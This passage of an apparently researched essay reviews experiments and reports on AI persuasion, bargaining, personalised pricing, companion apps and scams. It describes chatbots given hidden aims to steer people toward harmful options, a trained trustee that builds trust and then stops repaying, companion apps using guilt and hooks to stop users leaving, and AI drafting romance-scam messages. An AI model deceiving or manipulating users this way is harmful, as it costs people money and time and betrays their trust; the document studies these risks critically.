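| Invested some of the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |

The AI's lead over the cards was nearly 30 percentage points when the money was imaginary, but only 8 to 10 when people could lose some of their bonus. The two rows measure different things, so the smaller effect isn't entirely due to real money being at stake. Someone could ignore the AI's advice, stick with their own choice and still invest the bonus. But the contrast is a good reason not to use changes in an imaginary portfolio to predict what people will do with their savings.

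The people who invested may also not have made a mistake. In the American and British versions, the bonus would double if the investment grew by more than 5%, halve if it fell by more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. An investor could therefore gain £1 or lose 50p, which is a good bet on average as long as a large rise is at least half as likely as a large fall. Some of the people who kept their pound may have been too cautious, and the AI may have helped those who invested.

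The AI was less effective at getting people to part with money in the study's other two arms. In the policy arm, it argued about public policy, and participants could then donate part of their bonus to a campaign group that supported their view. The share who donated was between two and three percentage points higher with the AI than with the cards. In the health arm, the AI promoted a health supplement, and participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial. The share who did so was at most slightly more than one percentage point higher with the AI. Both differences could be due to chance.

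Manipulative tactics didn't reliably make the AI more persuasive. The researchers counted them only in the policy arm, where they appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was told to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't. The AI changed people's beliefs and actions about equally often with and without those instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because people resented them or because the AI tried them on people who were already resisting. In the investment arm, telling the AI to manipulate people made no significant difference to how many invested their bonus.

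Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also found that psychological tactics added little to the AI's influence. They gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial dilemmas, the harmful options included products that didn't exist and products that would make the buyer dependent on them. One AI tried to help, a second secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

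In the financial dilemmas, people moved towards harmful options about 60% of the time with either manipulative AI. They did so much less often with the helpful AI, though the paper gives the figure as 35.8% in one place and 28.3% in another. The list of tactics seems mainly to have made people suspicious. Of those who talked to the AI that had the list, 28.9% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the AI that had only the aim.

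This experiment is the closest of these to a swindle, because it is the only one in which the AI was clearly pushing people towards something bad for them. It is also the only one in which nobody could gain or lose money. Together with the DeepMind results, it suggests that an operator who knows nothing about manipulation may be able to manipulate people just by giving a capable model the wrong goal.

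### Advice with nothing to sell

Even with the helpful AI, people moved towards a harmful option in about three out of ten financial dilemmas. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) report that ordinary advice also changed real households' spending when no seller was involved.

If a family spends differently after talking to a sponsored chatbot, some of that change might have happened with an unsponsored one. Researchers need to compare the two to find out what the sponsor's instructions added. The book experiment did this with its neutral chatbot and found that the instructions added about 34 percentage points, not 39. The donation and petition experiments compared persuasion with a chat about something unrelated, so they measured the effect of the whole conversation.

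It also means that a chatbot could cost people money without anyone intending it to. That loss would not be value extraction, because nobody would be collecting the gain. But if an operator noticed that some of this advice also raised its revenue, it could turn the loss into extraction by leaving the advice unchanged.

### From a pound to a pension

The sums in these experiments are tiny:

| Experiment | What each person had at stake | What the AI changed |
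|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, books | A book that most people valued at under $1 | 39 points more picked a sponsored book than on a search page |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | £1 | 21.3p more given |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | £0.50 to £4 | 8p more given |
| Caffier and colleagues, written appeals | $0.10 | Less than a third of a cent more per post than human writers |
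| Akbulut and colleagues, investing | $1 or £1, of which they could lose half | 8 to 10 points more invested than with cards |
| Sabour and colleagues, dilemmas | Nothing | About 25 to 30 points more moved towards a harmful option than with a helpful AI |

The charity result shouldn't be scaled up to people's savings, because participants were giving away a bonus they had only just received, which is easier than giving up money they had earned and made plans for. If donations grew in proportion to the money available, a ten-minute chat would get the average person with £20,000 in savings to give away more than £4,000, which isn't believable.

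They also had little reason to be careful. Spending half an hour checking a chatbot's claims makes sense if you could lose £20,000, but not if you could lose at most a pound. In the book experiment, checking would also have been hard because the researchers had asked people not to look the books up online.

The petition study is the only one here that varied how much money people had available to give. People with a bonus of £2 or £4 gave 12p more after talking to the AI, which was about 4% of their average bonus, compared with 4.9% across all bonuses. The extra donation therefore grew with the bonus, though perhaps a little less than proportionally. But we can't infer from bonuses of £1 to £4 what would happen with a pension.

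A house is even harder to sell. The buyer usually has to see it, arrange a loan and wait weeks for the paperwork, and at each stage someone other than the seller may tell them it's a bad idea. The persuasive effects that researchers have followed up mostly faded within months. An AI could keep talking to the buyer throughout, but we can learn little from a single conversation about whether that would work.

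The results are more useful for thinking about everyday shopping, where the stakes are small and people don't check much. Suppose someone makes 100 purchases a year through a chatbot, and it changes 39 of them to a sponsored product that is no better but costs $1 more. They would lose $39 a year and probably never notice. With ten million such customers, sponsors and the operator would share $390 million a year. The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that people would switch despite the extra dollar. In the book experiment the customers weren't paying, and some people who would switch between free novels would refuse to switch to a more expensive brand of coffee.

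Large sums may still be at risk. Fraudsters already talk some people out of their life savings by finding the few who will believe them, rather than by moving everyone a little. An experiment that measures an average would easily miss this. If an AI could get one person in a thousand to hand over £20,000, we would expect only one case in a study of a thousand people, and no ethics committee would allow the study to use real savings. Yet the average loss would be £20 per person contacted, nearly a hundred times what the AI raised for Save the Children.

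## Can an AI learn one person's weak points from repeated choices and bargaining?

A seller who deals with the same person every week can see which offers that person accepts and adjust the next one. The AI in the persuasion experiments had little chance to do this, because each participant usually had only one conversation with it. The idea that a machine could learn to steer someone choice by choice comes from earlier work that used simple computer games without conversation.

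### Training a machine to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that they call adversaries. They did it in three steps:

1. They recorded people playing a game under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened to them so far.
2. They trained the adversary against this simulated player. By trial and error, it learned which rewards or events made the simulated player choose as the adversary's designers wanted.
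3. They ran the adversary against new people. In two of the three games, the network from step 1 followed each person's choices and gave the adversary a running summary of them.

The adversary trains on a simulation because it needs far more practice than real people could provide. A company with years of customer records could use those in step 1 instead of recordings from an experiment.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and earned a cent for each smiley face. The adversary tried to make them favour one side. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side, so it couldn't just make the target side pay better. The 157 participants still chose the target side 70% of the time.

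Simulations show that the adversary did this by putting rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and using up the other side's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that side. Some players who tried the other side and won nothing tended to go straight back to the target. The adversary would then place a reward on the side they had just left, where they would not see it.

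This is clearly steering, but it probably lost people very few rewards. Someone who always chose the target would collect 25, the same number they could expect from tossing a coin every time.

Another game tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. They made 9.5 mistakes on average when the rare symbols came at random, and 11.7 when the adversary chose the order. This adversary received no information about the person playing. It mostly put the rare symbols later in the game, when people in general make more mistakes.

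### A trustee that stops repaying

The trust game is closer to a swindle, because the adversary can keep money that a person entrusts to it. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and decided how many to send to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee chose how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible for itself.

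That version began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply. If a cautious investor sent only 4 units early on, the trustee would receive 12 and might return 9. The investor would more than double their money, and the trustee would give up only 9 units. If the investor then sent 16 units, the trustee would receive 48 and could keep them all. The adversary repaid nothing in the last round, when the investor's trust could no longer earn it anything.

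Against 209 people, the AI earned significantly more than a trustee that chose its repayments at random. In simulations that Dezfouli and colleagues describe in a supplement, it earned roughly 260 to 300 units out of a possible 600, depending on how they trained it.

The experimenters were adding money to the game, so the trustee's earnings don't measure what the investors lost. An investor who sent nothing would have finished with 200 units, or $2, and anyone who finished with more than that gained from playing. The pattern of repayments is stronger evidence of exploitation. The adversary had learned that people send more after a good repayment, and it made good repayments only while doing so was profitable.

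Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap. It also used early repayments to build trust, but later kept its repayments in proportion to what people sent. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) likewise uses a learning machine in the person's favour, in a repeated game where people try to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible. Whether the method favours the operator depends on the goal the operator gives it.

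### How personal was it?

These adversaries mainly exploited habits that people share. This is clearest in the attention game, where the adversary had no information about the individual. In the other two games, it responded to each person's history, but Dezfouli and colleagues didn't run those games without that information, so we can't tell how much it helped.

The adversary worked better with a good model of how people choose. On simulated humans, an adversary trained on human data reached 76%, while one trained against a standard learning algorithm reached 58%. Real people were somewhat harder to steer, and the adversary trained on human data reached 70% with them. These participants came from a different group than the people whose choices trained the model, which may explain part of the gap. An adversary can also push people into situations that were rare in the training data, where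 the model's predictions are less reliable.

The participants were also unusually vulnerable to manipulation. The adversary controlled every reward or symbol they saw, and they could not consult anyone or switch to another game. With only a few cents at stake, they had little reason to wonder why the squares behaved oddly.

### Bargaining with a language model

Later experiments with language models have mostly skipped the training. Researchers instead give a general-purpose model a goal and let it choose how to pursue it, an approach that also works in bargaining. Sabour and colleagues did this with a chatbot that had a hidden aim.

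In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students bargain with GPT-5 at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In one exercise, the students were selling a property and GPT-5 was the buyer. Suppose the seller would accept anything above £100,000 and the buyer would pay up to £200,000. The £100,000 between those limits is the "pie", and the price determines how they split it. The students got 39.7% of the pie on average. In this example, that means selling for about £139,700, compared with £150,000 for an even split.

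That is a poor result for people who had just finished a course on the subject. But the students were always the sellers, and the researchers didn't have students bargain with each other over the same property, so human buyers might have done just as well. The students were also bargaining for course credit, feedback and a place in a cash lottery, and they didn't lose their own money if they got a bad price.

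They did better in a job negotiation over several terms, such as salary and location, getting 53.8% of the pie, which isn't significantly different from half. Just beforehand, they had been taught how to trade a term they cared little about for one they cared about more. But this was a different task, and they did it at home, so the teaching may not fully explain the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also gave some models an extra component that tracked the other side's apparent preferences and another that planned tactics. These helped weaker models a lot, but when copies of GPT-5 negotiated with each other, they didn't detectably change how much value the deals created. A strong model may already infer enough about the other side from the conversation.

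In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 participants, mostly students in Osaka, bargain over ten rounds. Some faced another person and others faced GPT-5.4. In each round, the two players took turns proposing how to split 100 points, and a deal was worth less the longer it took to reach. The researchers paid participants according to the deals they made.

The AI didn't exploit people much. Those who bargained with it earned 2,265 yen on average, including a fixed fee of 500, compared with 2,242 yen for those who bargained with other people. When GPT-5.4 made the opening offer, it gave the other side 40 points in 128 of 130 cases. It also had no memory from one round to the next, so it couldn't learn that a particular person would accept less.

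An AI that could learn a person's weak points could have gained from it. People accepted about 86% of the AI's offers below 50 points. If we ignore what happens after a refusal, a proposer who offered 30 points instead of 40 would earn more from anyone who accepted the lower offer at least 74% of the time. Such an AI would soon offer 30 points every round to someone who always accepted it.

Software built specifically for bargaining tends to bargain harder than chatbots do. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with language models and with statistical agents designed for the game. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, even though the other side often refused them, while the language models were conservative. The restraint of today's chatbots in these games is therefore weak evidence of what a company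 could get from a system it had trained to maximise profit.

### Does it matter that it's a machine?

People are less generous to machines than to other people. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, participants opened by offering 41.7 points to another person but 38.2 to the AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found a larger difference in a game where three players split 12 points and any two of them could make a deal. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human. The gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds, or of depending on whether the AI was supposedly acting for a person.

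For an exploitative seller, it matters more whether people accept worse terms from a machine, and the experimental results on this conflict. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 626 people received a single offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, and rejecting it left both sides with nothing. Of those who thought the offer came from an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who thought it came from a person. Fu and colleagues found no such difference, with 86.0% accepting low opening offers from the AI and 85.3% accepting them from people. They also describe a repeated game by Borthakur and others in which people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person.

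The size of the offers may explain some of this. Most people will take 40 points out of 100 from anybody, so the proposer's identity can make little difference. An offer of 10 cents is insulting, but it may be less so when it comes from a machine.

People may also bargain differently when offers are repeated, because refusing a bad offer makes more sense if it might improve the next one. Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that people who were told they were training an AI to bargain changed their behaviour to appear fairer. If people are more careful when they know a system is learning from them, a seller has a reason not to tell them.

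Who receives an AI's earnings can also affect how people bargain with it. *Ultimatum Bargaining*, by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, found that people generally treated algorithms and humans alike, but were more willing to give up money when a person would receive the algorithm's earnings. In a version of Fu and colleagues' game where the AI's points could end up in a participant's pay, people accepted 97.6% of its low opening offers. That figure comes from only 26 people, and customers may feel less warmly towards a company's shareholders than students feel towards one another. Still, a sales bot might get better terms if it mentions that it works for a struggling family business.

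Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin in which people moved their counteroffers less when they bargained with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds. The purchases were imagined, but a buyer who assumes the seller's opening price is well researched gives up much of their bargaining power.

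### Charging each customer a different price

A seller who knows the most a customer would pay can charge that price without bargaining, persuading or waiting for a mistake.

Suppose a product costs £10 to supply. Anna would pay up to £100 for it and Ben up to £60. A seller that must charge everyone the same price makes the most profit, £100, by selling to both at £60. If it can tell them apart, it charges Anna £100 and Ben £60 and makes £140. Anna is £40 worse off, even though her preferences are consistent. This stretches the idea of value extraction a little, because a fully informed Anna would still buy at £100, and she loses only relative to the price she would have paid if the seller had known less about her.

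If Ben would instead pay at most £40, the best single price is £100, and Ben doesn't buy. With personal prices, the seller can offer him the product for £40 or slightly less, while Anna still pays £100. So whether personalised pricing hurts customers depends on what the seller would have charged otherwise.

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalized pricing with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service whose customers are businesses. The company first quoted random monthly prices to new customers. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how a customer's characteristics affected their willingness to pay, then tested prices based on those estimates on a new group.

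Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that customers would have paid and what they did pay. The working-paper version, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2021), puts the fall in consumer surplus under personalised pricing at 47% compared with the company's old price, and at 23% compared with the best single price. Together, those two figures imply the 31% in this table:

| | Monthly price | Profit, compared with $99 | Consumer surplus, compared with $99 |
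|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | $99 | – | – |
| Best single price | $327 | +55% | −31% |
| Personalised prices | Varied | +86% | −47% |

In the second experiment, nearly 70% of the customers who were given a personalised price got one below $327, and these tended to be smaller firms. But a price below $327 could still be above $99, and customers as a group did worse under personalised pricing than under a single price of either $99 or $327.

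About two-thirds of the customers' loss came from the single price of $327, which required no knowledge of any individual. As with the gym memberships, the seller could gain a lot by understanding its customers in general. In practice, ZipRecruiter raised its price to a uniform $249.

### What sellers do now

When Dubé and Misra published their study, nobody knew how common personalised pricing was, and there were few documented examples. Earlier research suggested that it might not be worth the trouble. For example, they cite an estimate that Netflix could raise its profits by only 0.8% if it set prices according to demographics. The FTC's preliminary findings from January 2025 describe companies that sell tools for setting prices based on data such as a shopper's location and browsing history, but don't establish how many people pay more as a result.

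CCIA, a technology industry lobby group, argues that in practice personalised pricing mostly means discounts for people who would otherwise leave. The ZipRecruiter results partly support this, since most customers would have got a price below the most profitable single price. But the value of a discount depends on the starting price, and a seller that offers most people discounts can raise its official price first.

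Chatbots could give sellers a much better estimate of what a customer would pay. ZipRecruiter had to infer this from facts such as the size of the customer's business. A person shopping through a chatbot will often type in their budget, and may add that they need the item by Friday.

### Which dealings are easy to learn from?

The trained adversaries had repeated choices to learn from, saw the result of each one immediately, and had a measurable goal. In the pricing experiment, ZipRecruiter instead learned by quoting one price to each of many customers. Repetition across people is enough to find weaknesses that many of them share, but to find a weakness specific to one person, a seller has to deal with that person often or already have data about them.

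For a seller, the goal is usually money, which is easy to measure. The other conditions vary a lot:

| Dealing | Same person, many times? | When does the seller see the result? | When does the buyer see a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries through an app | Yes | At once | Only by comparing prices |
| Extras in a mobile game | Yes | At once | When the bill arrives, if they check it |
| Restocking deals between firms | Yes | Within days | Soon, if they keep good accounts |
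| Buying a house | No | After weeks or months | Perhaps years later |
| Choosing a pension | Rarely | When the customer signs | Perhaps decades later |

A mobile game is probably the closest everyday equivalent of the 2020 experiments, because the operator can record every choice and control when the player wins. Players usually spend small sums, though these can add up for people who play a lot.

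Companies already use AI in some repeated bargaining. Revilla and Saenz, in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe how Walmart uses it to agree restocking terms with suppliers of cheap, frequently purchased goods. Fu and colleagues mention a haggling bot for customers of the fashion retailer ASOS, and another on Xianyu, a Chinese market for second-hand goods. A supplier that negotiates with Walmart every month gives Walmart plenty to learn from, but the supplier can learn too and can employ someone to check the terms.

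The adversary's strategy in the trust game would also be harder to repeat in a lasting relationship. It could keep everything in the tenth round because the game was set to end there. A grocer that wants to keep a customer for 20 years has no such last round, so it gains more by taking a little each week than by cheating them once. That limits how much it takes at a time, but also makes the loss harder to notice.

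An adviser selling a pension can't practise repeatedly on one customer, but a firm that sells thousands of pensions can still learn which pitch gets the most signatures. The firm finds out the same day whether a pitch worked, while the customer may not find out until retirement whether the pension was a good deal. The money-pump experiments showed that people learn from losses that are quick and obvious, so in a sale like this only the seller gets better with practice.

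## What does a long and trusting relationship with an AI add?

A chatbot can talk to the same person every day for years, whereas a pension adviser may meet a customer only twice. Most of the persuasion experiments measured a single conversation, so they may understate what an operator could gain from a long relationship.

People who come to trust a system may check less of its output, and they share things with it that no stranger would know. An article in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, imagines a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her burnout and her money troubles after a divorce. The hospital is short of staff, and she asks whether to take extra shifts at a reduced rate. Her employer runs the chatbot, which has enough information about her to pick the argument most likely to persuade her.

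An operator can also repeat an argument before its effect fades. Someone who regularly asks one assistant may stop asking anyone else, and would then lose the comparisons that protect customers in a competitive market.

But single conversations could also overstate an AI's influence. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that one conversation gives people no chance to learn whether an adviser deserves their trust.

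### Topping up an effect before it fades

In the follow-up to the opinion experiments, most of the AI's effect had gone within ten months. That matters less if the AI can talk to the person again. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and half of any shift wears off each month:

| Shift in opinion | Start | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation only | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
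| Monthly conversations that restore the first effect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Monthly conversations that each add 10 points | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 |

The last row probably overstates what the operator can achieve, because an argument has less effect on someone who has already heard it three times. But even if the effect doesn't grow, an operator that can keep it from fading can wait until the person votes, renews a contract or inherits money.

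The closest evidence is about how much people want an AI's company, not what they buy. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were warm and friendly, and others were cold and formal. By the end, people who had talked to a warm version wanted future AI companionship more than those who had talked to a cold one, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference.

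This is what we would expect if repetition sustained the effect. However, the people in the longer study talked to the chatbot until the end of the month, so we can't tell whether the effect built up over 20 conversations or came from the last few.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

The warm versions also made people more attached. People felt 6 points sadder at the end of conversations than with the cold versions, and 10 points more understood. They initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but that gap shrank to 4 points over the month. After four weeks, warmth had not detectably improved people's emotional or social health.

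Kirk and colleagues regard wanting a chatbot more while liking it less as a sign of dependence, and they found this pattern in 23% of participants. Most of that group would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too, since warmth added only about one person for every 23 who received it. Discussing emotional topics with a warm chatbot added about one in 11. Some people may also have shown the pattern because their ratings drifted by chance.

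Private information made less difference than the nurse's example suggests. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most of these outcomes. In a separate Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had information about them. But neither study used a chatbot to sell anything, so they don't show what an operator could do with the information.

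An operator could collect a lot of personal information. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), non-judgmental and affirming replies encourage users to disclose more, which strengthens the relationship and their reliance on it. In the British trial, people's comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, including the cold ones.

A long relationship may also weaken a person's ties to other people who give them advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults, in which those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems. A flattering AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. That would help a dishonest seller, because friends and relatives often warn people against bad deals.

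Attachment may also have benefits. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey of people who use AI companions that linked attachment both to greater wellbeing and to a less clear sense of self. It also describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it. These studies measured feelings and habits, and none showed that anyone lost money.

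### When users try to leave

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, which gives the companies behind them a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. With another AI playing the user, they collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, did this.

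The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an imagined exchange that ended in one of the same replies, except that the neutral one was blander, and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

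| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs their arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that they haven't answered | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says they are leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 70 |

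The curiosity hook kept people on the app longest and did not measurably harm their goodwill. They were no more inclined to criticise the app to others than after the neutral reply. Needy and controlling replies did much more damage, so a company that wants repeat business has a reason to avoid them, but that motive does little to discourage the hook.

People don't seem to have enjoyed the extra time. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they were leaving. Many people stayed long enough to reply politely, even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

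The hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't appear to depend on an established relationship. A long relationship mainly gives the app more chances to use the hook. An extra 82 seconds every day would add up to about eight hours a year. The true figure is probably much lower, because people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of real chats that De Freitas and colleagues examined. Users would presumably also learn that the "one more thing" is rarely worth waiting for.

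This is evidence that users lose time, though only a minute or so per goodbye. We don't know how many real users lose that time, because the audit counted replies to simulated users.

### Friendship before fraud

Some scammers already rely on long relationships. In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal spends weeks or months befriending someone by text, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

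For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them survivors of trafficking and forced labour. All 34 people interviewed about AI since mid-2024 said they had used language models in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, which is mostly scripted conversation that AI could take over. Senior staff still handled the stage where victims hand over their money, and the researchers found no scam that AI ran from start to finish.

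The insiders said automation hadn't gone further because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. The earlier comparison between a chatbot and a salesperson on £20 an hour therefore doesn't apply to every fraudster. But the price of AI has been falling, and fraudsters who replaced workers with it would also leave fewer people and buildings for the police to find.

To compare an AI with a human, researchers had 22 volunteers exchange messages with one of each for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, and they trusted the AI more. When each partner finally asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

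Those percentages represent roughly ten people and four. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, which could explain part of the gap. And installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The result is good evidence that an AI can win trust over a week, but it only weakly indicates how much more money an AI would steal than a human would.

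Gressel and colleagues report that scammers drop people who have little money or rarely reply, because each target takes weeks of attention. Those people would lose that protection if an AI could carry on the conversations with little human effort, since it could keep in touch for months until they were lonelier or richer.

### How often do people hand over decisions?

Scams and companion apps are unusual cases. The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AI to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that users were giving up their own judgement.

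In 13,172 conversations, or about 0.9%, users handed over significant personal decisions or actions to a moderate or severe degree. In many of these, Claude wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, which the user appeared to send unchanged. Relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers, and money also came up often.

Far fewer conversations contained signs of harm. In 0.018%, or about one in 5,600, the user had acted on Claude's advice in a way that seemed to go against their values, usually by sending a message they then regretted. In another 0.048%, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship over an imagined conspiracy. Some of these people lost money, but the study doesn't estimate how many or how much.

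Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so. Most of the people who adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, so they had no regret to report. But the AI classifier makes mistakes, and at rates this low even a few false alarms would noticeably inflate the figures.

The figures are also per conversation, not per person. If users had 300 conversations a year and regretted actions were spread evenly, about 5% of users would have one each year. If a small group of users accounted for most of them, the share would be much lower. The study looked at each conversation separately, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

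This shows that some people will follow an assistant's instructions in important parts of their lives, but none of it is value extraction, because Anthropic gained nothing from a text message that a user regretted sending. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which they risked giving up their judgement, but less often than usual when they showed regret over what they had done. A company that trains its models to earn approval could therefore encourage this dependence without meaning to.

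### Do people catch a bad adviser?

A company with regular customers risks losing future income if it cheats them. Suppose a customer pays £20 a month for an assistant and would otherwise stay for another year. The company could make £50 by steering them to a bad insurance policy. If the customer is certain to notice and leave, the company loses £240 to gain £50. If only one customer in ten notices and leaves, it loses an average of £24 per customer, so cheating is profitable. The break-even point is about one in five. A scammer who plans to disappear after the first payment has no future income to lose.

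A long relationship therefore protects the customer better if they can spot bad advice. Jones and colleagues tested this by having people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI. For the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the first experiment, people learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they became more careful. When the always-wrong AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question but only 35% on the fourth.

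The AI then persuaded 61% of participants to switch their answer on a last question, even though they had just seen it get four answers wrong. They had been unsure about that question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Many participants couldn't tell whether the AI was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them, and a customer who took deception for a mistake might forgive it.

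When people didn't learn the correct answers, an AI that had always given bad advice was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. People often can't tell whether real advice was good either. They may take decades to discover that a pension is bad, and someone who loses a job after following career advice can't be sure the advice was to blame.

An AI can also behave well before it cheats. In the first experiment, the AI gave 24 people four correct answers and then a false one, which 23 of them accepted. The trained adversary in the trust game learned the same strategy.

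Still, people do leave. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. About a quarter of those 439 (108 people) had stopped using chatbots altogether, although the people who didn't reply may have been more or less likely to quit.

Many of those who stay may have good reason to. Someone who finds a reliable doctor saves time by not getting a second opinion on every sore throat. An assistant that gives good advice for years deserves similar trust, and Flourish shows that even a companion app can let people leave when they say goodbye. But the operator can change the assistant's instructions without changing its manner. A customer who has had five years of good advice about recipes and tax returns would have no easy way to notice if the assistant started recommending pensions for commission.

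## Could an AI steer people with honest arguments and good deals?

An AI could steer even someone who trusts nobody and makes no mistakes. It would only have to find something that benefits both that person and its operator, then explain truthfully why the person should do it. By contrast, an assistant that secretly earns commission on pensions relies on its customer's misplaced trust.

Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, making something easier for them, and giving them information. A good deal mainly changes people's incentives, and an honest argument gives them information. Teaching people to choose more consistently wouldn't stop either kind of steering, and neither would a ban on lying.

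### Persuasion as market making

A market maker buys shares from people who want to sell now, then sells them at a slightly higher price to people who want to buy later. Everyone gets the trade they wanted, and the market maker keeps the difference. Someone who knows what many people want can do the same with favours, jobs or votes.

Robert Caro's biography *Master of the Senate* describes how Lyndon Johnson did this in the 1950s. When he became leader of the Senate Democrats, the post carried almost no formal power, and his two predecessors had lost their seats. Senators received committee places largely by seniority, so many sat on committees that didn't suit them. Johnson treated all 203 places as open to trade.

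Suppose one senator sits on the Agriculture Committee and wants Finance, a second sits on Finance and wants Foreign Relations, and a third sits on Foreign Relations and wants Agriculture. No two of them can make a swap that suits both, but all three can swap if somebody knows what each one wants. All three get a committee they prefer, and they owe Johnson a favour. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Casella and Macé (2020) note that vote trading between legislators is well documented in the US Congress.

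An AI could do this on a much larger scale. There were about 286,000 possible three-way swaps among the 96 senators of Johnson's day, but there are more than 300 quadrillion among a million people. An AI that knew what those people wanted could search far more of the possibilities than a politician could, and explain each deal in terms that mattered to the person hearing it. People who had benefited would come back and tell it more, which would help it find the next deal. If this is right, an AI may be able to out-persuade the best human persuaders even if it uses only honest persuasion.

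The opportunity is smaller than the number of possible swaps suggests, though, because people can usually use money instead. Someone with a bicycle who wants a guitar can sell one and buy the other. Senators couldn't sell their committee places, so they needed someone to find a matching set of swaps. A dealmaker is therefore most useful where people can't or won't use cash. Kidney exchange programmes, for example, already use software to find swaps among patients whose willing donors don't match them.

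### Are honesty and good deals enough?

One objection is that people are easier to steer with lies. Public health campaigns have given people true information about diet and exercise for years, with limited success, while fad diets spread quickly.

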